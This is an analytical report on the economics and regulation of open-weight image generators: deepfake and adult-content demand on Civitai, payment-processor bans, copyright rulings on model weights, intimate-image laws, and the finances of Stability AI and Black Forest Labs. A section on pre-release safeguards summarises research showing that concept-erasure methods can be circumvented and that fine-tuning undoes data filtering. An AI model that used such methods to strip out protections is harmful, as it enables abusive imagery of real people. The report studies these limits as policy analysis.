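On Civitai, deepfake models accounted for about 12% of Stable Diffusion and FLUX downloads combined. The trend was worse, as 44% of the FLUX LoRAs uploaded in December 2024 imitated real people. The download share was far lower on Hugging Face, at 0.05% for Stable Diffusion and 3.3% for FLUX, partly because automated requests inflate the total there. Realistic Vision, a general-purpose checkpoint, had 1.5 million downloads on Civitai by January 2025, a tenth as many as all the "Celebrity" models combined.

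Adult content as a whole is a much bigger part of hobbyist demand. Wei and colleagues found that NSFW models got 3.3 times the downloads of other models. If that ratio applies to average downloads per model, the 17% of models tagged NSFW received about 40% of downloads. This is a rough estimate, and downloads don't measure how often people used the models.

The firms that train base models earn nothing from this demand, and even the people who make the variants earn little. Users had tipped the makers of the 34,439 "Celebrity" models about $1,500 in total, or four cents per model. Only the sharing site, which sells computing to the same people, had much money at stake.

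### Payment firms and the split of Civitai

OctoML, which provided Civitai's computing, ended the relationship in December 2023, according to 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*. The news site had revealed that people were using Civitai to generate pictures that could count as child sexual abuse material. Civitai found other GPUs, but card payments were harder to replace.

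According to Civitai (2025), payment processors told it in January 2025 to remove all NSFW material or lose the ability to take payments. Civitai tightened its rules instead. In *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025), Civitai told users that its processor still considered it too risky. The processor then left a day early, on 22 May. Civitai said it had "months of runway", meaning enough cash to continue for that long. It also expected to pay its creators less, including those who made harmless landscape LoRAs, because it funds their pool from the previous month's revenue.

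The day after the processor left, Civitai announced that it would remove all models and pictures of real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* quotes the company as saying that specialist payment firms required this before they would continue talks. Wei and colleagues had published their findings on such models ten months earlier, and people could already ask Civitai to take down their likeness, but the company banned the models only when its income was threatened.

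Users copied more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. That is about one for every seven models that Hawkins and colleagues had counted, so the ban had some effect, since most models did not reappear on the best-known alternative. Hugging Face's rules already forbade models of people who had not consented, but the company seems to have acted mainly on complaints. Tensor.Art, also under pressure from payment firms, soon restricted adult and celebrity models, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*.

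Two more restrictions followed in July 2025. Civitai blocked visitors from the United Kingdom as new duties under the Online Safety Act took effect, including strong age checks for pornography. Fines under the act can reach 10% of worldwide revenue, and a small company may well find it cheaper to leave a country than to comply. Stability AI also changed its acceptable-use policy to forbid sexually explicit images. Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) announced that Stability AI's core models would be removed from the site's generator. Stability AI could enforce its policy on Civitai, an identifiable business, but not on the people who had already downloaded the models.

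Civitai's payments never fully recovered that year. The number of people buying Buzz, the site's credits, fell 53%, from 29,500 in April to 13,800 in September. The new rules and the British block may explain part of the fall, but most of it probably came from the loss of card payments, since the site still allowed adult content. If each lost customer had spent $10 a month, the price of the cheapest membership, the company would have lost about $157,000 a month. Even in April, only about one visitor in 340 bought credits, assuming the site still had the 10 million monthly visitors it had in late 2023.

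In October 2025 Civitai turned a filtered version of its site, Civitai Green, into a separate business with its own credits, which people could buy by card. The main site kept its adult material, but users could no longer spend the free credits they earned there on NSFW images. Civitai promised that the main site would stay "freedom-first". Since April 2026, however, civitai.com has excluded adult content, which is now on civitai.red. Civitai.red accepts only cryptocurrency, according to *The creator-first Civitai alternative*, an advertisement by its competitor Sogni.

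Civitai.com and civitai.red still have much in common. According to update notes collected by Releasebot, in November 2026 makers could give the same model a different title and cover picture on each site, but the files, reviews and download counts were shared. Civitai checks the civitai.com version for mature content. On civitai.red, a badge marks base models whose licences forbid such content, a restriction that hobbyists once ignored but that now determines what a model can be used for on a commercial site.

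Civitai lost its ordinary payment services because it served this demand, but it would have lost part of its audience by refusing. The size of that part is unclear because Civitai has not published separate figures for the two sites. Developers that sell to businesses face an easier decision. A design department does not want an image service known for pornography, so Black Forest Labs loses little by filtering its API. It also loses little when hobbyists remove the limits from a downloaded copy, unless the resulting scandals draw the attention of its customers or lawmakers.

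### Whether weights contain the pictures they learned from

Real people's faces make up a minority of what hobbyists copy. Wei and colleagues put 65% of Civitai's models in a theme covering fictional characters and entertainment, and Wagner and Cetinic found Dragon Ball and Gundam in one of the busiest groups of tags. Somebody usually owns the rights to these characters and could sue the person who made a picture, the site that shared the LoRA or the developer of the base model. Cases against developers raise the question of whether the model file is itself a copy of the training pictures, which matters especially when the weights are released.

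The size of the first Stable Diffusion suggests that it does not store copies of most of its training pictures. It fits into about two gigabytes and learned from roughly two billion pictures, which leaves one byte for each, enough for a single letter. But a model can memorise a picture that it sees many times. Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, took the 350,000 pictures that appeared most often in the training data and tried to reproduce each one 500 times. They recovered 109 near-copies, or about 0.03% of the pictures most likely to have been memorised.

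The leading British case is Getty Images v Stability AI. Getty, which sells stock photographs, dropped its claim about training during the trial because it lacked evidence that any training took place in Britain. It also dropped its claim about generated pictures after Stability AI blocked the relevant prompts on its own service. Getty's remaining copyright claim concerned the model's weights. British law forbids people to import or distribute an article that is an "infringing copy", and Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was one.

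In the High Court, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith ruled on 4 November 2025 that an "article" can be electronic, so copyright law could in principle cover a downloadable model. But she held that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy, because its weights do not store or reproduce Getty's photographs. Getty won a small part of the case under trade mark law, because early versions of the model sometimes put its watermarks on images. The judge held Stability AI, rather than the user, responsible for the watermarks because the company could have controlled the training pictures. In December she gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy".

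One week after the British judgment, a Munich court reached nearly the opposite conclusion, though about a language model. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, had shown that OpenAI's chatbot could repeat the lyrics of well-known songs. The court held that having the lyrics in the weights counted as copying, even though the model stored them only as probabilities. The decisions conflict less than they appear to, because GEMA proved that the model had memorised particular works, whereas Getty's case did not depend on showing this for particular photographs. An image model proven to produce near-copies could therefore fare worse in Germany than Stable Diffusion did in London.

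In Andersen v Stability AI, a group of artists sued Stability AI, Midjourney and others in California. Judge William Orrick let the main copyright claims go ahead in August 2024, including the claim that Stability AI's model contains the artists' work and that distributing it encourages infringement. The artists had quoted Stability AI's chief executive, who had boasted of compressing 100,000 gigabytes of pictures into a two-gigabyte file that could recreate them. Orrick found only that the claims were plausible enough to examine, not that model weights are copies.

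A smaller Chinese case may be a greater threat to sharing sites. A website in Hangzhou let users train and share LoRAs, and some users had uploaded LoRAs of Ultraman, a Japanese television superhero. In 2024 the Hangzhou Internet Court held that the site had contributed to infringement, and a higher court upheld the decision. The damages were only 30,000 yuan, around $4,000, but the principle would be expensive for a site with tens of thousands of character LoRAs if other countries adopted it.

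Developers would like courts to treat a model's weights as the developer's own copyrighted work, so that they can enforce their licences. To defend themselves against infringement claims, they also need the weights to contain no one else's copyrighted work. Both positions can be right, but a company that publishes its model risks more if the second fails, because it could not recall the copies after a court ruled against it. The owner of a closed model could quickly block certain prompts or replace the model.

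### Laws on intimate pictures and on released models

In early 2025, the United States had no federal ban on generating or sharing intimate deepfakes, according to Hawkins and colleagues. The Take It Down Act partly changed this in May 2025 by making it a crime to knowingly publish them. Since May 2026, platforms that host users' content have also had to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The law deals with pictures rather than models, so a website that offers a LoRA of a real person with harmless sample pictures is not obviously breaking it.

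Since February 2026, it has been a crime in England and Wales to create an intimate picture of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one, even if nobody shares it. The Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, also proposed an offence of making, possessing or supplying AI tools designed to produce child sexual abuse material. The offence would apply to the model file as well as its output. Because it depends on what the tool was made or adapted for, it would cover a variant built to produce such material but not a general base model.

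The European Union is the main jurisdiction with special rules for released weights. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act excuses developers of free and open-source models from most of the documentation, unless the model is powerful enough to pose a "systemic risk". They must still follow a copyright policy and publish the summary. The Commission's guidelines from July 2025 count a licence as open only if it allows anyone to use, change and share the model. A model limited to non-commercial use, such as FLUX.2 [dev], would not qualify.

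The guidelines also treat a text-to-image model as general-purpose, and so covered by the rules, if its training took more than $10^{23}$ arithmetic operations. If GPUs run at about a third of their top speed, the 314,000 GPU-hours Alibaba reported for Z-Image come to about $4 \times 10^{23}$ operations, which is over the threshold. Stable Diffusion 1 comes to about half the threshold. Someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the extra training uses more than a third of the original computing. An hour of LoRA training on a gaming card uses about a millionth of it, so the makers of nearly all variants, including abusive ones, fall outside these rules and have to be dealt with under other laws.

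### What developers do before release

Developers of open models say they can make a model much less useful for abuse before they publish it. Black Forest Labs says on its model cards that it filters sexual pictures out of the training data and works with the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, to remove known abuse material. It then trains the model further to suppress certain subjects and has outside testers examine versions before release. The licence for its non-commercial models requires users to run a filter or check the pictures themselves.

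Filtering training data can damage a model. In 2022, Stability AI removed far more sexual material from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0 than it had for version 1. It loosened the filter a few weeks later, after users complained that the model drew people badly. Filtering was also suspected of damaging Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Output filters work well on a company's own servers, but home users can switch them off.

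Extra training to suppress a subject seems to be the weakest protection. *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods for Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Pham et al., 2023) tested seven published techniques for making a model forget a subject, and recovered the supposedly erased subject in every case without changing any weights. The techniques had taught the models to avoid the subject when prompted in the usual way, but had not removed the underlying knowledge.

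Keeping material out of the training data should last longer than removing it later, because there is nothing to recover. The best direct test comes from language models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) trained models without texts on biological weapons and then tried to teach them the subject. The models resisted up to 10,000 training steps, much longer than models that had learned the subject and then received safety training. This result may not carry over to image models, which may be easier to teach, since a few thousand pictures are often enough for a new style.

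The history of variants gives reason to doubt that filtering training data can do much against fine-tuning. Pony's developer trained on millions of pictures to add what the big companies had filtered out. This was expensive, but only one person had to pay for it, and everyone else could download the file. Filtering therefore raises the cost for the first person who wants to undo it, but hardly at all for later users. Hawkins and colleagues also doubt that filters can do much against fine-tuning, although they did not test this. Deepfake models are even harder to prevent, because a base model that can already draw convincing faces only needs to learn one more.

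Outside tests usually show how a model behaves at release, not after someone has fine-tuned it. To test for that, outside testers would have to fine-tune the model themselves and report how much effort it took. In Britain, they also risked prosecution if they checked whether a model could produce child sexual abuse material, because creating it is a crime even in a test. In November 2025 the government proposed letting approved testers run such checks.

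Closed models can be abused too. In January 2026 users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, turned ordinary photographs of real women into sexualised pictures. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised pictures in 11 days. Regulators in several countries intervened, and within about two weeks xAI had restricted the feature for everyone. Black Forest Labs could restrict its API in the same way, but not the copies of FLUX that people already have on their own computers.

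## Stability AI: wide use and little income

Stability AI paid for much of the work on the first Stable Diffusion and became the best-known company to give away an image model. It raised more than $100 million in 2022 and had almost run out of cash about a year later. Its record is a good test of the argument that developers earn little from releasing weights for free, though an imperfect one because the company also spent far more than its image business could have supported.

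### Who made Stable Diffusion and who paid for it

Emad Mostaque, a former hedge fund manager, founded Stability AI in London in 2019. Semafor's *Stability AI is on shaky ground as it burns through cash* (2023) reports that researchers at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich were already working on early versions of Stable Diffusion when Mostaque offered to fund their open-source models and PhD research. Runway, a New York company, was another partner.

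Semafor was also the first to report that Stability AI had committed to spend $75 million with Amazon Web Services (AWS), a commitment Mostaque guaranteed with his own wealth. Computing for the final training run of Stable Diffusion 1 would have cost about $600,000, less than 1% of that sum.

The free release quickly attracted investors. Mathews and Garfinkle (2024), in *Inside the $1 billion love affair between Stability AI’s ‘complicated’ founder*, reconstructed the funding round for Fortune from interviews and internal documents. About ten days after the first public test, an employee of Coatue, a New York hedge fund, wrote to Mostaque, surprised that so few AI developers were truly open-source. Coatue agreed to invest $50 million at a valuation of $500 million. Lightspeed Venture Partners then joined, and the round closed on 19 September 2022 with $101 million at a valuation of $1 billion.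 A few weeks earlier, smaller investors had valued the company at $100 million.

Stability AI used some of the money it raised to pay old bills. A former employee told Mathews and Garfinkle that the company cleared its backlog with AWS only after Coatue and Lightspeed had invested.

### What the company expected to sell

Stability AI's first product was DreamStudio, a website where people could use Stable Diffusion without installing it. The company also sold access through an API. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion startup Stability AI needs new capital* reported in April 2023 that revenue from the two did not cover the company's costs. Shortly after the release, Stability AI had claimed more than ten million daily users, but only a small percentage of them brought in any money.

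Mostaque did not expect Stability AI to rely on income from DreamStudio. He argued that closed models were the worse business because companies with other sources of income would push down the price of such models. He expected firms and governments to want models they owned and could inspect, which Stability AI would build for them. He also considered opening offices in countries whose sovereign wealth funds invested in the company, though Semafor reported that he seemed to have dropped this plan by April 2023.

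The plan to give away the model and charge for work that nobody could copy was reasonable on paper. Semafor compared it with Red Hat, which built a business on the free Linux operating system and was bought by IBM for about $34 billion in 2019. But Red Hat never had to pay for supercomputers. Stability AI also had trouble winning contracts. According to The Decoder, deals with Samsung, Snap and Canva fell through, and Data Center Dynamics reported that the promised national models never appeared.

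### What it earned and what it spent

Stability AI did not publish its financial results, so most of the figures come from unnamed insiders and leaked documents. The table lists the outlet that reported each figure.

| Period | Figure | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | $1.2 million in revenue | Bloomberg, November 2023 |
| Autumn 2023 | About $8 million a month spent on bills and payroll | Bloomberg, November 2023 |
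| 2023, as forecast in October | $11 million in revenue, $153 million in costs | Forbes, March 2024 |
| 2024, as forecast in October 2023 | $139 million from reselling computing, 98% of revenue | Forbes, March 2024 |
| February 2024 | $5.4 million in revenue | Forbes, March 2024 |
| January to March 2024 | Under $5 million in revenue, over $30 million lost, close to $100 million owed | The Information, May 2024 |
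| 2024 | £43.9 million in revenue | Stability AI's British accounts, filed December 2025 |

Fortune (2023) republished the Bloomberg story. Data Center Dynamics, The Decoder and the newsletter article *Instability at Stability AI* repeated the Forbes figures. Reuters' *Stability AI discusses sale amid cash crunch, The Information reports* (2024) repeated the figures from The Information.

The forecast of $153 million for 2023 comes to almost $13 million a month, well above the $8 million in the Bloomberg story. Unpaid bills probably account for part of the difference. The Forbes documents show that Stability AI underpaid AWS by $1 million for July and did not plan to pay $7 million for August. It also owed $1 million to Google Cloud and $600,000 to CoreWeave, another cloud company. By then it had less than $4 million in cash. Bloomberg had reported that the chipmaker Intel invested just under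 $50 million, but according to Forbes only $20 million arrived.

In its plan for 2024, Stability AI expected little income from its models. If $139 million was 98% of revenue, everything else came to about $3 million for the year. That is hard to reconcile with the $3 million the company expected for November 2023 alone, so the $139 million may have included some existing income. Either way, Stability AI hoped to make most of its money by renting out computing that it was struggling to pay for. Reported revenue for the first quarter of 2024 was about a seventh of the planned rate.

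The two figures for early 2024 contradict each other, because the company can't have earned $5.4 million in February and less than $5 million in the whole quarter. The British accounts fit the higher figure better. Endole's *Stability Ai Ltd*, a summary of the company's filings, gives revenue of £43.9 million for 2024, or about $56 million, an average of $4.7 million a month. The Information's source may have left out some kinds of income, or sales may have risen sharply later in the year.

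The accounts are the strongest evidence of the company's income, but Endole's summary does not break down the total by product. The total could include one-off licences, resold computing or payments from Stability AI's American parent company. Even if all $56 million came from customers for the company's models, it was little more than a third of the costs forecast for 2023.

### The break with investors

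Coatue lost confidence within months. By the end of January 2023 Sri Viswanath, the Coatue partner on the board, had told Stability AI that it should look for a new chief executive, according to Mathews and Garfinkle. The company tried to raise another large round, at a valuation that Bloomberg put at about $4 billion, but no investor would lead it. Mostaque disputes that formal talks about a valuation took place.

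In June 2023 Forbes published allegations, which Mostaque denied, that he had exaggerated his credentials and the company's partnerships. Lightspeed then complained that some of the company's figures did not match what it had heard before. Coatue and Lightspeed both gave up their places in the boardroom that autumn. On 24 October Coatue sent a letter, first reported by Bloomberg, demanding that Mostaque resign and the company seek a buyer. Mostaque, who held a majority of the votes, stayed in his post.

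According to Nicol-Schwarz, writing for the European news site Sifted, Stability AI changed course in late 2023 and decided to put its most advanced models behind a paywall for business customers.

Stability AI also lost senior staff. Ed Newton-Rex, who ran the audio team, resigned because he disagreed with the company's view that it could train on copyrighted work without permission. Several of the original Stable Diffusion researchers, whom Mostaque had hired from the Munich group, left and later founded Black Forest Labs.

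Mostaque resigned on 23 March 2024. *Stability AI's Emad Mostaque is out following an investor mutiny* (Metz and Bergen, 2024) describes an exodus of staff before he left. He told Fortune that "there are better CEOs than me to scale a business". Two executives ran the company while it looked for a buyer or new money. Talks with Hugging Face ended without a deal, and The Decoder reported earlier discussions with the AI companies Cohere and Jasper.

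### The rescue

Palazzolo first reported the eventual solution, a new investment, in *Stability AI in Talks to Raise Money From Group Including Sean Parker* in May 2024. Parker, Facebook's first president, led the investors with Prem Akkaraju, a former head of the visual effects company Weta Digital. Stability AI announced the deal on 25 June and made Akkaraju chief executive.

The company did not say how much it had raised. Reuters' *Cash-strapped Stability AI raises $80 million with new CEO and board* (2024) took the $80 million figure from one unnamed person. Suppliers also agreed to forgive about $100 million in unpaid bills and to cancel about $300 million in future commitments, mostly for cloud computing. It is unclear who reported this first, as The Drum's *Weekly AI Recap* (2024) credits the Wall Street Journal and Complete Music Update (2024) credits The Information.

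On these figures, suppliers wrote off more than the new investors put in. The Information also expected the deal to shrink the stakes of some earlier investors, who had contributed over $100 million. Cloud companies and early shareholders therefore bore much of the cost of models that others use for free.

In December 2024 Akkaraju told a Fortune conference that the business was growing at triple-digit rates and no longer had any debt (Hays, 2024, *Stability AI's new CEO, hired six months ago, says business growing*). The British company's accounts partly support this. Its cash rose from £3.3 million to £19 million during 2024, but its liabilities also rose, to £65 million, and exceeded its assets by £42 million. Liabilities can include money owed to a parent company and payments received for work not yet done, so Akkaraju may have meant only that the company no longer owed money to suppliers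 or banks. The company filed these accounts on 27 December 2025, almost three months after the deadline listed in Companies House's *Company Overview for STABILITY AI LTD (12295325)*.

### From images to music

Under Akkaraju, Stability AI sells mainly to media and entertainment companies. The film director James Cameron joined its board in September 2024. The advertising group WPP invested in the company and became a partner in 2025. The games publisher Electronic Arts agreed the same year to develop models with Stability AI. Universal Music Group formed an alliance with it in October 2025 to build AI music tools, and Warner Music Group followed in November.

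Electronic Arts, Universal and Warner, which already had deals with Stability AI, then bought shares in a $76 million funding round on 25 August 2026, along with Sony Music Group, the chipmaker AMD's investment arm and several earlier backers. Stability AI (2026) calls this its Series B and puts its total funding under Akkaraju at $232 million, including two share sales and convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. If the 2024 rescue brought in $80 million, the notes would have raised roughly another $76 million. Variety first reported the round, according to The Next Web's *Stability AI raises $76mn from Universal, Warner, Sony Music and EA* (2026).

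Stability AI did not disclose its valuation, so it is unclear whether it is back to the $1 billion of 2022. Three of the new shareholders were already its partners, so the round is weaker evidence of profit than one funded by investors with no other business with the company. Copyright cases against the company continue.

In an announcement, Stability AI now describes itself as a leader in "purpose-built AI products for professional creatives across music, gaming, and entertainment". The announcement does not specify how much of its work is audio, and the company's income by product is not public, but audio is clearly prominent. Stable Audio comes first on the company's home page, which also offers image, video and 3D models, and the three biggest record companies are now shareholders.

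Stability AI's last open image model was Stable Diffusion 3.5, released in October 2024. SiliconANGLE's *Major record labels, AMD back $76M round for Stability AI* (2026) still calls it the newest, nearly two years later. The company is still in the image business, and in April 2026 it launched Brand Studio, a paid online service for marketing teams. It also still releases open weights. Stable Audio 3.0, from May 2026, consists of three downloadable models and one available only through the API.

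Stability AI says it trained the Stable Audio 3.0 family entirely on licensed music. A rival can copy the weights, but not Stability AI's agreements with Universal and Warner or a record company's willingness to let its artists use the product. Teece would call these complementary assets, and Stability AI had few of them when it released Stable Diffusion. It is not known whether these assets bring in enough money.

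Use of the older models has continued to grow without new releases. The company counted more than 150 million downloads in June 2024, according to SiliconANGLE's *Stability AI appoints new CEO and closes funding round reportedly worth $80M* (2024), and 350 million by August 2026. These totals include automated requests, but the free weights still have a large audience, which did not oblige Stability AI to keep making image models.

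### Why income was low and losses were high

People have blamed Stability AI's troubles on its free models, its computing bills, its management, a weak paid product and stronger rivals. Some of these affect income and others affect costs. If publishing the weights cost Stability AI nine-tenths of its potential 2023 income, a closed company would have earned $110 million instead of $11 million, but with the same costs it would still have lost $43 million. Open release may well explain why so little money came in, but it can't explain the near-bankruptcy on its own.

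Computing was the largest cost, at $99 million of the $153 million forecast for 2023, or about 165 times the cost of the final training run of Stable Diffusion 1. Semafor reported that Mostaque let researchers use expensive server time without oversight, and the company was also working on language, audio and video models. GPU usage records would show how much of the computing the image business needed. If most of it went to other research, the company could have cut it without losing image customers. If most of it went to generating images for DreamStudio and the API, Stability AI was charging too little for them. Even with free computing, the company would still have lost money, because the remaining $54 million in costs, mostly for staff, was five times its income.

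Management is hard to separate from spending, since Mostaque approved both the contracts and the hiring. Former employees told Fortune that there was no structure and their tasks changed from day to day. Coatue asked for a product plan, and a person who worked on the plan said nobody mentioned it again after it was sent. Mostaque replied that a fixed business strategy would have been "weird" for such a young research company. According to The Decoder, he also said the company had only begun to focus on revenue in late 2023, which suggests that it made little effort to sell for about a year.

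The change of chief executive partly tests whether poor management had held back revenue. Revenue in 2024 was about five times the forecast for 2023, which suggests that a more commercial company could earn much more from the same reputation. However, Akkaraju also changed what the company sold, and the push for revenue had begun before he arrived. Quarterly sales for each product would help separate these causes. If income from the existing API and licences jumped soon after June 2024, the reason was probably better management. Growth from new contracts with advertisers and games companies would be weaker evidence that Mostaque had sold the old products badly.

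DreamStudio was a weak product because it offered little that customers couldn't get elsewhere. An awkward interface doesn't seem to have been the main problem, since millions of people used Midjourney even though they had to type commands into Discord, a chat program. The best evidence of why customers left would be a survey of people who stopped paying for DreamStudio. Those who moved to Midjourney wanted better pictures or an easier way to get them, which suggests the product was at fault. Others installed Stable Diffusion at home or found a cheaper host, and they left because the weights were free. The reasons Samsung, Snap and Canva gave for turning down a deal would be just as informative.

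Stability AI's rivals improved. Semafor reported in April 2023 that Midjourney had overtaken OpenAI's DALL·E as the leader in image generation, and OpenAI released DALL·E 3 that September. Monthly sales figures from August 2022 onwards would show whether Stability AI lost customers each time a better closed model came out. The few known figures suggest that it didn't. Revenue was $1.2 million in August 2023, and the company expected $3 million for November, when competition was at its strongest. Rivals may have kept Stability AI from winning customers, but there is no sign that they took away an established business.

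The evidence that open release contributed to Stability AI's low income is more direct, because other companies earned money from Stable Diffusion. Users of the Lensa app spent an estimated $8 million in five days, nearly three-quarters of the revenue Stability AI forecast for all of 2023. A 10% fee would have brought the company $800,000. Measuring the full effect would require knowing how much other apps and hosts earned from the model, and how many of them would have paid for it instead of using something else.

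Open release therefore seems the best explanation for the low income, though the neglect of sales is nearly as good an explanation. The losses came mainly from spending that management did not control.

### What a closed Stable Diffusion might have earned

DALL·E 2 and Midjourney, both closed, came out within a few months of Stable Diffusion, and they fared very differently. OpenAI said in September 2022 that 1.5 million people were making more than two million pictures a day with DALL·E 2. From that November, its API price was 2 cents for a 1024×1024-pixel picture. At that price for every picture, OpenAI would have taken in $40,000 a day, or about $15 million a year. The real figure was probably lower, because OpenAI gave users free credits every month.

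Midjourney earned far more than Stability AI. Its revenue was reportedly $50 million in one year and $200 million in the next, and Sacra estimates its annual recurring revenue at about $200 million. It had a small staff and no outside investors, so it could make a profit on revenue that would have left Stability AI deep in debt.

A closed Stable Diffusion would probably have earned between DALL·E 2's $15 million a year and the $50 million Midjourney earned in its first year. It lacked OpenAI's name and the polished look of Midjourney's pictures, and much of its appeal came from the freedom to modify it. At $50 million, Stability AI would have earned over four times its 2023 forecast and still lost about $100 million. To cover its costs, it would have needed revenue like that of Midjourney's second year.

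Closing the model would also have had disadvantages. Coatue first wrote to Mostaque partly because the company was open, and the $101 million Stability then raised was about nine times its revenue forecast for 2023. An unknown London company with a closed model similar to DALL·E 2 might have raised far less. Stability would also have lost the LoRAs, ControlNets and other free work that kept Stable Diffusion useful after better base models appeared.

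Stability AI may not have been able to hold back Stable Diffusion's weights in 2022, because university researchers and Runway had made the model with it. When Runway published version 1.5 that October, Stability AI asked Hugging Face to take the file down, then withdrew the request. It had more control over SDXL, which its own staff trained, and could have sold that model for some months before publishing the weights. SDXL was not good enough to compete with Midjourney for individual subscribers, but app makers like Prisma Labs might have paid for early access. By the time Stability AI began charging for access to its best models, it was already leaving AWS bills unpaid.

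## Black Forest Labs: releasing some models and selling others

Former Stability AI researchers founded Black Forest Labs in 2024 and kept their best model closed from the first day. A year after its first release, the company was earning nearly seven times as much a month as Stability AI had at the same point. It is the strongest counterexample to the argument that open-weight developers cannot earn much, although much of the money seems to come from models the public cannot download.

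### The founders and their first offer

Robin Rombach and Andreas Blattmann, the first two authors of the 2021 paper on latent diffusion, worked together at universities in Heidelberg and Munich before joining Stability AI. *From The Forest to The Stratosphere*, an article from Germany's trade and investment agency, GTAI, lists ten founders of Black Forest Labs, several of whom had known each other since university. They include Rombach, Blattmann, Patrick Esser and Dominik Lorenz, four of the paper's five authors. The company has its headquarters in Freiburg, in south-west Germany, and a second office in San Francisco.

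The company launched on 1 August 2024 with $31 million from investors led by Andreessen Horowitz, the American venture capital firm that had also backed Civitai. Midha, Mascorro and colleagues (2024), in *Investing in Black Forest Labs*, gave the firm's reasons. They called base models the "first mile" of the business and expected other companies' engineers to build the apps. App makers such as Prisma Labs had already done this with Stable Diffusion, without paying its developers. Black Forest Labs' first offer gave them more reason to pay:

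- FLUX.1 [schnell], a fast model, was free for any use under Apache 2.0.
- FLUX.1 [dev] was free to download for research and private use, but businesses needed a paid licence.
- FLUX.1 [pro], the best of the three, was available only as a paid service.

Black Forest Labs calls this approach "open core", a software industry term for giving away a basic product and charging for a better version. The company says its paid models allow it to keep sharing open ones.

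Black Forest Labs soon found a large customer in xAI, Elon Musk's company. Quartz reported in 2024 that the image tool in xAI's chatbot, Grok, ran on a FLUX model. xAI added the tool within two weeks of FLUX's launch, before hobbyists had time to build much on the model, so the free weights can have done little to win the contract. The founders' reputation probably helped more, although they owed much of it to Stable Diffusion, which was also free.

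### How the line between free and paid has moved

The table shows each main generation of image models. Its quality comparisons come from Artificial Analysis, except the last, which comes from Black Forest Labs.

| Closed model | Released | Downloadable counterpart | Delay | Quality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 [pro] | August 2024 | [dev] and [schnell] | None | Voters chose [dev] over [pro] about 43% of the time |
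| FLUX1.1 [pro] | October 2024 | None | | |
| FLUX.1 Kontext [pro], for editing | May 2025 | Kontext [dev] | About four weeks | |
| FLUX.2 [pro] and [flex] | November 2025 | [dev], then the smaller [klein] models | None for [dev], 51 days for [klein] | [dev] two points behind [pro] |
| FLUX 3 Image | Early October 2026 | FLUX 3 Image Klein | About two weeks | Not known |
| FLUX 3.1 Image | 3 December 2026 | None so far | | 14 ranking places above FLUX 3 Image |

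Black Forest Labs was most generous with FLUX.2. It released the weights of a 32-billion-parameter model on the same day as the paid version, and voters comparing their images could hardly tell the two apart. Businesses still needed a licence to use the open-weight model, but researchers at rival companies could study it.

FLUX 3 has no downloadable image model of that size. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3* (2026) introduced the family on 23 July with early access to video, and image generation followed in the autumn. gen-ai.news' *Black Forest Labs launches Flux 3 Image with multi-step editing* (2026) reported on 2 October that open weights would come within a few weeks. Black Forest Labs released them on 15 October, but only for the small FLUX 3 Image Klein, which has 5.6 billion parameters. Klein has the main features of the full model, including 4K pictures and boxes that limit an edit to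 one area. Black Forest Labs did not include the full model in its published comparison, so outsiders cannot tell how much quality a user gives up by using Klein.

FLUX 3 is also the first generation without an image generator under Apache 2.0. Black Forest Labs still gives some components away outright, such as the autoencoder it published with FLUX.2. An autoencoder can't generate an image from a prompt by itself, so giving it away loses the company few sales.

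FLUX 3.1 Image has no open version yet. Judging by earlier releases, a small one may follow within weeks or not at all. Black Forest Labs reports that the new model ranks fourteen places above FLUX 3 Image, but this does not show how often people would prefer it. The difference could be small if models in that part of the list have similar scores.

The price of the closed models has fallen as well. FLUX1.1 [pro] costs 4 cents a picture, while FLUX 3.1 Image costs 1.5 cents in its faster mode. At that price the company has to sell about 2.7 times as many pictures for the same revenue. FLUX 3 Image Klein costs 0.9 cents through the same API, so a customer who wants the best model pays 0.6 cents more. Its low price makes the closed model a serious competitor to the company's own free model.

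### What the revenue figures measure

Sacra estimates that Black Forest Labs had $96 million in annualised revenue in August 2025. Particle News, a site that summarises other outlets, attributes the same figure to Handelsblatt, a German business newspaper, and Parameter gives $96.3 million. These reports may all come from one source, so their agreement adds little evidence for the figure. The company has not published its revenue, and Lazarus (2026) reported in February in *The AI startup that has quietly become one of Europe’s most valuable* that it declined to give an exact figure.

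Annual recurring revenue is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so $96 million corresponds to about $8 million in August 2025. The company's sales in its first year were lower, at about $48 million if monthly revenue rose in a straight line from zero in August 2024.

Startbase's *From the idyllic Black Forest to the world's leading AI developers* repeats press reports of a yearly turnover of almost $100 million, which probably confuses the two measures. It also gives the company 86% of the market for commercial image generation. The two figures can't both be right, because they imply a total market of about $112 million a year, and Midjourney alone reportedly earned $200 million.

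The biggest known contract is with Meta. Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Pay $140 Million to Use Black Forest Labs AI* (2025) reported that Meta had committed $35 million for the first year and $105 million for the second. The figures came from one unnamed person, and Meta declined to comment.

Several other large numbers circulate, and three of them happen to be about $300 million.

| Figure | What it is | Origin |
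|---|---|---|
| $96 million | Annual recurring revenue, August 2025 | Sacra's estimate; also attributed to Handelsblatt |
| $140 million | Meta's commitment over two years | One unnamed person, through Bloomberg |
| About $300 million | Value of all contracts with partners, including Meta's | Sacra |
| About $350 million | Orders not yet fulfilled, late 2025 | Attributed to Handelsblatt |
| $300 million | Forecast of annual recurring revenue for fiscal 2026 | Parameter |
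| $300 million | Investment announced in December 2025 | The company |

Of these figures, only the investment comes from the company itself, and it is not income. The contracts are promises of payment over several years. Customers usually pay what they sign for, but promised money does not always arrive, as Stability AI found with Intel's investment. The contracts may also have exit clauses that press reports don't mention.

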